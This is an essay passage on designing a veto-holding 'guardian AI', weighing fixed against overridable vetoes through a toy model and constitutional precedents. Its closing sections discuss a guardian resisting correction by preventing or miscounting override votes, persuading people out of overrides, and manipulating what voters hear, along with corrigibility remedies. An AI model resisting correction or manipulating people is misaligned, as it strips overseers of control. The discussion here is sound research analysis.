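Rost assesses the imagined AI on six standards that people commonly apply to unelected institutions and finds that its design makes it fail four of them. Better institutions might deal with two of these problems. Independent reviewers could enforce the limits of the AI's mandate, and several AIs could check one another so that no single failure would be a disaster. The other two are harder to solve. Citizens could not assess the reasons the AI gave for its decisions or effectively contest what it did. Rost thinks political theory has no answer to these two problems yet, because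 it has always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds.

The argument is conceptual and depends heavily on why people cannot follow the AI's reasoning. If they only lack the tools to inspect it, researchers may one day supply them, but no tool will be enough if the reasoning is beyond any human mind. Rost expects the latter, since an AI limited to reasoning that humans can follow would lose much of its advantage. But an AI that is hard to follow on climate or trade can still give a clear reason for blocking a particular vote.

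Rost also considers the objection that the conclusion is circular, because standards designed for human rulers are bound to condemn a superhuman one. Rost replies that the standards are not rigged, since they give mixed results for existing institutions. Those results show that the standards can distinguish between human institutions, but not that a superhuman ruler could ever pass. Rost accepts that some failures may reveal a limit of the theory rather than a fault in the AI.

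Some checks don't depend on understanding an official's reasoning. A German constitutional judge's term ends after 12 years even if nobody can follow the judge's opinions, and a Roman dictator, another of Rost's examples, had to give up office within six months. A similar deadline for an AI guardian would still apply if people couldn't understand the AI, but the AI might be powerful enough to ignore it. Rost observes that a formal right to override the AI is worth little if people lack the practical ability to use it, and the same is true of a deadline they can't enforce.

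### A simple model of fixed and open vetoes

If people can override the guardian's veto, they can correct its mistakes, but they can also make mistakes that the veto would have prevented. The following model, devised for this comparison, illustrates the trade-off with invented numbers and is not based on any published study.

Suppose the guardian vetoes a decision. The veto is right with probability *q*, in which case it prevents a loss of *L*. If it is wrong, it causes a loss of *c* for each year it lasts. Each year there is a chance *r* that the issue lapses, for example because nobody wants the blocked practice any more. Nobody can override a fixed veto, but people override an open one at a rate of *h* a year if it is wrong and *g* a year if it is right.

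1. A wrong fixed veto lasts until the issue lapses, which takes 1/*r* years on average, so it costs *c*/*r*.
2. A wrong open veto lasts until the issue lapses or people override it, whichever happens first. That takes 1/(*h* + *r*) years on average. Opening the veto therefore saves *c*/*r* − *c*/(*h* + *r*), which equals *ch*/(*r*(*h* + *r*)).
3. A right open veto fails if people override it before the issue lapses. The chance of this is *g*/(*g* + *r*), and the loss is then *L*.
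4. Multiplying the saving by the chance that the veto is wrong, and the loss by the chance that it is right, shows that an open veto does better when:

(1 − *q*)·*ch*/(*r*(*h* + *r*)) > *qL*·*g*/(*g* + *r*)

Suppose the guardian is right nine times out of ten (*q* = 0.9) and issues last 1,000 years on average (*r* = 0.001). People overturn a wrong open veto at a rate of 5% a year (*h* = 0.05) and a right one at a hundredth of that rate (*g* = 0.0005). A wrong veto does one unit of harm a year (*c* = 1). A wrong fixed veto then lasts 1,000 years on average, and a wrong open one less than 20. The left side of the formula comes to about 98, and the right side to 0.3*L*. The open veto does better when *L* is below about 327, that is, when the harm a right veto prevents is less than the harm of about 327 years under a wrong one.

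An open veto can do better even though the guardian is right 90% of the time, because the guardian's rare mistakes last so long. If the guardian were right 99% of the time, the limit on *L* would fall to about 30.

The result depends on people being able to tell good vetoes from bad ones. If they overturn right vetoes as quickly as wrong ones (*g* = 0.05), the limit falls from 327 to about 111. That is also the point below which a fixed veto does more harm than good, because 0.9 × 111 is about 100, the expected harm from its mistakes. An open veto is then never the best choice, since people would do better with no veto below 111 and with a fixed one above it.

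Rost's argument bears directly on these rates. If people cannot understand a guardian's reasons, they may overturn its right vetoes about as often as its wrong ones, and *g* rises towards *h*. A very persuasive guardian could instead talk people out of overriding its mistakes, so that *h* falls towards *g*. Either change removes the advantage of letting people decide.

The open veto does best when issues never go away. As *r* approaches zero, the expected loss from a wrong fixed veto grows without limit, while the expected loss from opening the veto never exceeds *qL*. An open veto is then better for any finite *L*, however accurate the guardian is, as long as the guardian is sometimes wrong and people would eventually overturn its mistakes. But if people have any chance each year of overturning a right veto, they will eventually do that too, so an open veto would only delay harmful decisions.

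Among other simplifications, the model assumes that the yearly chance of an override is constant, but people might learn from experience or grow used to obeying. It also gives a loss in the distant future the same weight as one today.

### Extinction cannot be amended either

A defender of the fixed veto can object to the words "any finite *L*" because some human decisions, including the vote in Case A, would also close every correction channel. If people override a guardian that is rightly stopping them from releasing a deadly virus, nobody may be left to regret it, elect new leaders or write a new constitution. *AGI and Lock-in* counts human extinction as a lock-in event. It also gives the example of independent groups settling space in different directions until they can no longer coordinate.

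Extinction makes *L* enormous, because the loss includes everything later generations would have had. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that humanity's existence is worth 100 units a year and would otherwise last a million years. *L* is then 100 million instead of a few hundred. With the other numbers unchanged, the open veto does better only if the yearly chance of overriding a right veto is below about one in a billion. No human institution has a record of reliability close to that.

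It also changes the result when issues never lapse. The open veto did better there because the loss from a wrong veto kept growing while *L* stayed the same. Suppose instead that a harmful decision causes a loss of *d* a year for as long as a wrong veto would have lasted. The average loss is then *d*/*r*, which grows as fast as the loss from a wrong veto, so the length of time cancels out. As *r* approaches zero, the open veto does better only if (1 − *q*)*c* is greater than *qd*. If the guardian is right 90% of the time, the yearly loss from the harmful decision would have to be less than a ninth of that from a wrong veto.

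A guardian's mistakes and extinction are both permanent, so permanence alone is no reason to prefer one risk to the other. The choice depends on how likely each is and how bad it would be in an ordinary year.

Treating extinction as infinitely bad would not settle whether people should be able to overrule the guardian. Any chance of extinction would then outweigh every other consideration, but extinction could result from overriding a right veto or from obeying a wrong one. For example, a guardian with a strict ban on nuclear weapons might stop people from using a nuclear explosion to deflect an asteroid. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions that an institution could halt technological progress to protect its values from drift, and that this might keep it from leaving Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable. People would still have to estimate whether overriding the guardian or obeying it was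 more likely to cause extinction.

The case for a fixed veto is also much narrower than the threat of extinction suggests. In Case B, people could give up the new practice if it turned out badly, so *L* is limited by the time they would need to notice the mistake and reverse it. The advantage of a fixed veto applies to decisions that nobody can reverse, and most collective decisions can be reversed. Somebody also has to decide which decisions are irreversible, and this can lead to a permanent mistake if the guardian classes a harmless decision as irreversible or the majority insists that an irreversible one is safe.

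A wrong veto can also do terrible harm in ordinary times. The clause that protected the import of slaves into the United States lapsed in 1808, and Congress banned the trade from the first day it could. If the clause had had no end date, a guardian enforcing it would have kept protecting the slave trade, however many people voted to stop it.

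## Could a guardian's veto be made open to correction?

The clause that protected the American slave trade had an end date. End dates are one of several devices that restrain a majority without blocking it permanently, and the makers of a guardian AI could build any of them into its veto. Ideally, the chosen device would still stop the 80% in Case A from designing descendants who cannot dissent, but let people in Case B adopt the practice they have good reason to want.

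### Delay: the House of Lords

Until 1911, Britain's unelected House of Lords could legally block any bill for good. The Lords rejected the government's budget in 1909. After two elections and a long struggle, Parliament passed the Parliament Act 1911, which reduced most of this absolute veto to a power to delay. The Lords could now hold up a bill on tax or spending for only a month. Most other bills could become law without the Lords' consent if the elected House of Commons passed them in three successive sessions over at least two years. The Parliament Act 1949 cut this to two sessions and one year.

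Seven laws passed this way between 1911 and 2004. One was the 1949 Act itself, so the Commons used its override power to shorten the delay it faced. Another, in 2000, gave gay men the same age of consent as everybody else, after the Lords had blocked the change for two years. Sex between men was a crime in 1911, and most legislators of that time would have been appalled by an equal age of consent. As in Case B, later people wanted something their predecessors would have forbidden, and a suspensive veto delayed the change without preventing it.

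A delay does not always calm people down. In January 1913, the Commons passed a bill for Irish home rule, which the Lords held up until 1914. During the delay, unionists and nationalists in Ireland raised rival private armies, and the unionists smuggled in about 25,000 rifles. The bill became law in 1914 but never took effect.

A guardian with only this kind of veto would postpone Case A for a year or two. But the Acts make an exception that fits Case A well. The Lords keep an absolute veto over any bill to extend a parliament beyond five years, so the Commons alone cannot cancel the next election.

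The Commons might try to get round the exception by using the Acts to repeal it and then postponing the election, a two-step method like Portugal's double revision. Britain's highest court discussed this in *Jackson v Attorney General* (2005), a challenge to the ban on hunting with dogs. Lord Bingham thought the law allowed the two steps, but most of the judges who considered the point disagreed. Because the case was about hunting, the judges' remarks on this point do not bind later courts.

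### Override: Canada's section 33

Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, adopted in 1982, lets legislatures overrule judges on many rights. Under section 33, the notwithstanding clause, a legislature can declare by simple majority that a law applies despite the Charter's fundamental freedoms, legal rights or equality rights. The declaration lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it. Legislatures cannot use the clause to override the right to vote or stand for election. The clause was a compromise between provincial premiers who did not want judges to have the last word and a federal government that insisted on the time limit.

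A legislature can also respond to a ruling by writing a better law. For this reason, *The Charter Dialogue between Courts and Legislatures* (Hogg and Bushell, 1997) described judicial review as the start of a dialogue rather than a veto. Legislatures acted after the ruling in about 80% of the 65 cases it examined in which courts had struck down a law under the Charter. They did so within two years in 28 cases, and before the appeals were over in another 11.

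Critics objected that the count included any action by a legislature, even repealing the law the court had ruled against, which looks more like obedience than dialogue. A summary by the Centre for Constitutional Studies (2019) describes the opposite complaint, that legislatures often redrafted a law to pursue the same objective and so ignored the judges' advice. The count shows that a ruling rarely ended the matter, but not whether the judges were right or whether the second law was better than the first.

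A guardian that took part in such a dialogue would explain which part of a decision broke its rule and let people try again. Such an exchange might have changed the 1600 physician's mind about heart transplants, and people in Case B might persuade the guardian in the same way. In Case A, the majority might find a gentler way to reduce conflict, such as teaching children to argue without hatred. It might also propose creating descendants who can dissent but never want to, and the guardian would have to recognise this as the same proposal.

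Section 33 does not require any such exchange. Canadian legislatures had used it 26 times by 2026, almost half of them since 2018, and often attached it to a law before any court had ruled. Koshan, in *The Notwithstanding Clause x 4 in Alberta*, describes four uses within a month in late 2025, through two statutes. One of the statutes ended a strike by 51,000 teachers and imposed a contract much like one that nearly 90% of them had rejected. Milligan (2026) reports in *Concerns rise for future after Alberta Teachers’ Association loses injunction bid* that a judge refused in March 2026 to suspend that law while the teachers' challenge continued.

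The other Alberta statute shields restrictions on transgender young people's health care, the names they use at school and their participation in sport. Opponents argued that the health-care restrictions were really criminal law, which only the federal Parliament can make, and that section 33 therefore could not protect them. A judge rejected the argument, and the opponents intend to appeal, according to Western Standard's *Judge dismisses legal challenge to UCP's use of the notwithstanding clause*.

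The most important ruling so far concerns Quebec's Bill 21, a 2019 law that bans teachers, police officers and some other public employees from wearing religious symbols at work. In *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)*, decided on 27 November 2026, the Supreme Court of Canada upheld Quebec's use of section 33 and left most of the law in force. But all seven judges struck down a requirement that members of the provincial legislature keep their faces uncovered, because it infringed democratic rights that section 33 cannot override.

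The judges disagreed about what courts may do after an override. According to Torys' *Notwithstanding, But Not Without Scrutiny* (2026), four of the seven thought a court may still declare that a law violates people's rights, even though the law stays in force. The Court made no such declaration about Bill 21. In *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding* (2026), Hartery doubts that the point is settled, because only one of the four squarely had to decide it. Nine judges are due to consider it in a Saskatchewan case in March 2027.

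A guardian could have a similar power to keep objecting after people overrule it. In the Saskatchewan case, the province's appeal court wrote that the Charter "is not written in disappearing ink", meaning that people still have their rights while an override suspends them. The guardian could go on publishing its reasons, and voters might change their minds after seeing the results. This would burden people very little in Case B, since the practice would go ahead. It would not help in Case A once the new generation could not act on the criticism.

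Without further limits, section 33 would be a poor defence against Case A. A bare majority of the legislature can invoke the override immediately, and children designed during its first five years would stay as they were after it lapsed. Three of the judges in the Bill 21 case held that a legislature may not use the override to impair rights permanently or extinguish them. That limit would stop Case A, but a majority of the Court did not adopt it.

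### Expiry dates

Quebec's legislature renewed the override for Bill 21 in 2024 and must decide again in 2029. The school board that led the challenge lost after seven years in court. Its chair called the ruling "the end of the legal road" and promised to keep lobbying and campaigning, according to CityNews' *Supreme Court of Canada upholds most of Quebec’s secularism law* (2026). An expiry date gives the losers a date to work towards, and Quebec's Court of Appeal observed in 2024 that the five-year limit guarantees an election between one use and the next, according to CTV News' *Quebec Appeal Court Bill 21 ruling fuels debate on notwithstanding clause*.

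Quebec has also given up an override. In 1988 it used section 33 to keep its restrictions on English shop signs after the Supreme Court struck down an earlier version. In 1993, when the five years were nearly over, it dropped the override and allowed other languages as long as French was the most prominent. Alberta used the clause in 2000 to protect a law limiting marriage to opposite-sex couples. Koshan notes that the law expired in 2005 without anyone having challenged it in court.

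Expiry dates can also become a formality. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress passed the Patriot Act and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006, it made 14 of them permanent.

A guardian's makers would have to choose what expires. If the guardian's whole mandate lapsed after a fixed period, as in Goertzel's plan for a handover, the majority in Case A would only have to wait. Allowing renewal by vote would not help, since the same 80% could vote against it.

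An expiry date on people's decisions would work better. The guardian could allow a doubtful decision for 20 years, provided that it ended unless people renewed it and that they could then undo it. People in Case B could begin the new practice at once. The majority in Case A could not meet the second condition, because letting a law lapse would not give the descendants back the ability to dissent. The guardian would not have to decide whether either proposal was good, but it would still have to decide whether people could really undo it, and a practice that is easy to repeal on paper may be hard to give up after 20 years.

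### Higher thresholds for deeper changes

Some constitutions require more agreement for more fundamental changes. South Africa's National Assembly can amend most provisions by a two-thirds vote. Amending the Bill of Rights also requires the support of six of the nine provinces in the second chamber. Changing the founding values, which include human dignity and universal adult suffrage, requires the support of six provinces and 75% of the Assembly. In December 2021, a proposal to allow the state to take land without compensation failed in the Assembly with 204 of the 267 votes it needed.

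Spain requires repeated approval to change the most protected parts of its constitution. Both chambers must approve the change by two-thirds, an election must follow, the new chambers must approve it by two-thirds again, and voters must then accept it in a referendum. Spain has never completed this procedure, though it has amended other parts of the constitution by an easier one. The protected parts don't include the article that sets up the harder procedure, so politicians could in theory use the easier one to abolish it. South Africa closed this gap by requiring a 75% vote to change the rule that requires a 75% vote.

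Voting thresholds alone cannot separate Case A from Case B, since both have 80% support. A guardian would also need to grade decisions by how hard they are to undo. Case A would then go in the highest grade and Case B in a low one, where a single vote might be enough. If the makers graded decisions by subject instead, as both of these constitutions do, they would probably put whatever horrified them in the highest grade, including the practice in Case B.

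### Several guardians

The makers could also divide the veto among several AIs, built by separate groups and serving fixed terms. Some constitutional courts are set up similarly. In South Korea, the president, the National Assembly and the chief justice each choose three of the nine judges, who serve six-year terms. In April 2025, the court voted 8 to 0 to remove President Yoon Suk Yeol from office for declaring martial law, and one of the eight was a judge he had appointed. But six months earlier, the court had only six judges because the Assembly had not filled three vacant seats, and it had to suspend the rule that at least seven judges must hear a case.

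How many guardians it takes to block a decision matters more than how many there are. Suppose there are five, each objects by mistake to 10% of harmless decisions and misses 10% of harmful ones, and their mistakes are independent. If any one of them can veto, they will block about 41% of harmless decisions (1 − 0.9⁵). If all five must object to block a decision, they will miss about 41% of harmful ones. If at least three must object, both error rates are about 0.9%.

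Having separate makers build the five guardians is supposed to make the guardians' mistakes independent. But makers who live at the same time share many beliefs, and no voting rule can correct a mistake that all five guardians share. For example, five groups of physicians in 1600 would probably all have condemned heart transplants.

Fixed terms address this problem by letting later people build some of the guardians. With staggered terms of 50 years, people would replace one guardian every ten years, and the third new guardian would arrive between 20 and 30 years after a vote. Three new guardians that understood the practice in Case B could then allow it. But the 80% in Case A could use the same vacancies to install three guardians that agreed with them, so fixed terms would in effect turn an absolute veto into one that only delays changes.

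### Three votes over forty years

The following design combines delay with a high threshold:

1. The guardian blocks a decision and publishes its reasons. If at least two-thirds of voters supported the decision, that vote counts as the first.
2. People vote again 20 years later, and a third time 20 years after that.
3. If support reaches two-thirds each time, the veto falls. If it ever drops below two-thirds, the count starts again.

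Suppose, as in the earlier calculation about Jefferson's limit, that everyone lives to 80 and there are equal numbers of adults at every age from 18. Suppose also that support among the original voters stays at 80%. By the second vote, people who have come of age since the first make up 32% of the electorate (20/62), and the proposal passes if 39% of these newcomers support it. By the third, newcomers make up 65% (40/62), and the proposal needs support from 59% of them. Requiring a third vote would therefore stop the first generation from passing the proposal against the wishes of most newcomers, which it could do if only two votes were required.

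This helps in Case A because the majority could not redesign anyone until the veto was lifted. The newcomers in both later votes would be ordinary people who could say what they thought of a plan to make their own children incapable of objecting. But the plan would go ahead if 59% of them approved. In Case B, people would get the practice they wanted after 40 years, and some would die before then. By comparison, a wrong fixed veto lasted 1,000 years on average in the earlier model of reversal.

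The makers could add an exception, like the one in the Parliament Acts, so that no number of votes could authorise a decision that made later votes impossible or meaningless. Case A would then stay blocked, and Case B would still get through. But the exception would itself be a small absolute veto. If the guardian wrongly applied it to Case B, people could not correct the mistake by voting.

### Waiting the guardian out

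The main objection to all these designs is that they fail against the majority they are most needed to stop. A majority determined to do something catastrophic can wait out a delay, renew an override, fill vacancies with guardians it likes, or vote to abolish the guardian. The Commons did something like this when it used the 1911 Act to shorten the Lords' delay. On this view, a guardian that people can correct can only advise and delay.

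The makers could at least remove the shortcuts by also requiring three votes over 40 years to dismiss the guardian or change the interval between votes. A majority would then gain nothing by trying to remove or weaken the guardian first, though a patient majority would still win.

Defenders of delay can reply that few majorities are so patient, and that waiting separates lasting judgments from passing ones. Suppose half of the decisions that the guardian blocks rest on lasting judgments, with a 90% chance of reaching two-thirds at each later vote, and half rest on passing moods, with a 30% chance. If two more votes are required, 81% of the first group and 9% of the second will pass both, so nine out of ten decisions that pass will rest on lasting judgments. Canadian governments have sometimes retreated much faster. In 1998, Alberta's government proposed using section 33 to limit compensation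 for people whom the province had sterilised by force, but withdrew the plan almost at once after a public outcry. Public pressure also led Ontario to repeal a law against striking school workers in 2022, but this was the only one of the 12 uses of section 33 since 2018 that such pressure reversed.

This reply assumes that opinion is free to change. If a government, a company or an AI system controlled what people heard for 40 years, a bad decision might keep a 90% chance of passing each vote, and the delay would filter out no more bad decisions than good ones. The delay could also help the manipulators by giving them time to educate the young voters whose support they needed. The guardian would have to watch for censorship and fraud throughout the period, like Ely's referee, and refuse to count a vote that was not free. A guardian that disliked the result would then have a reason to find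 fault with the vote.

A lasting majority can also be wrong without anyone manipulating it. A waiting period filters out short-lived beliefs, but prejudices can last for centuries. Doctors in Alberta sterilised about 2,800 people under a law that stood from 1928 to 1972. Nobody held the votes this design requires, but successive legislatures kept the law for 44 years, which is longer than the whole waiting period.

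The objection is much weaker when people can reverse a decision, because a mistake that survives three votes can still be undone by a fourth. It holds for irreversible decisions, which a purely suspensive veto would only postpone. The Parliament Acts and section 33 both partly reflect this distinction, since each lets a majority decide almost everything except whether to hold the next election.

### Can a guardian accept defeat?

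All of these devices depend on the guardian giving way when the rules require it. The House of Lords accepted the Parliament Act under threat, not out of respect for the text. It passed the Act in August 1911, by 131 votes to 114, after King George V had promised to create enough new lords to outvote the Act's opponents. No one could threaten a guardian AI that had overwhelming force, so its willingness to give way would have to come from its own goals.

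Most goals would give a guardian a reason to resist correction. A guardian built to prevent what its rule forbids would expect to fail if people overruled it, so it would have a reason to prevent the third vote or miscount it. Writing the override into its constitution would not remove that reason. "Corrigibility", a 2015 paper by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, examines the problem of designing an AI that would not resist its makers' attempts to correct it or shut it down.

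One method the 2015 paper considered is to make the AI indifferent to being overruled. Suppose a guardian assigns a value of 100 to a future in which its veto stands and 0 to one in which people overrule it. Its makers could add 100 to the second value, so that the guardian expects the same value either way and has no reason to interfere with the vote. But it would also have no reason to keep the voting system working, or to make sure any new AI it built would accept an override. Adding more than 100 would give it a reason to provoke people into overruling it. The paper found that none of the methods it examined solved the whole problem.

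People could overrule the guardian on small matters every few years for practice. This would keep the procedure for doing so in use and might expose a guardian that resisted, but it would not expose one that planned to resist only on important matters.

The makers could instead leave the police and the army under human control, so that the guardian could announce a veto but not enforce it. People could then overrule the guardian even if its goals were faulty. But the guardian would also depend on human officials to stop Case A, and most of them might have voted for it.
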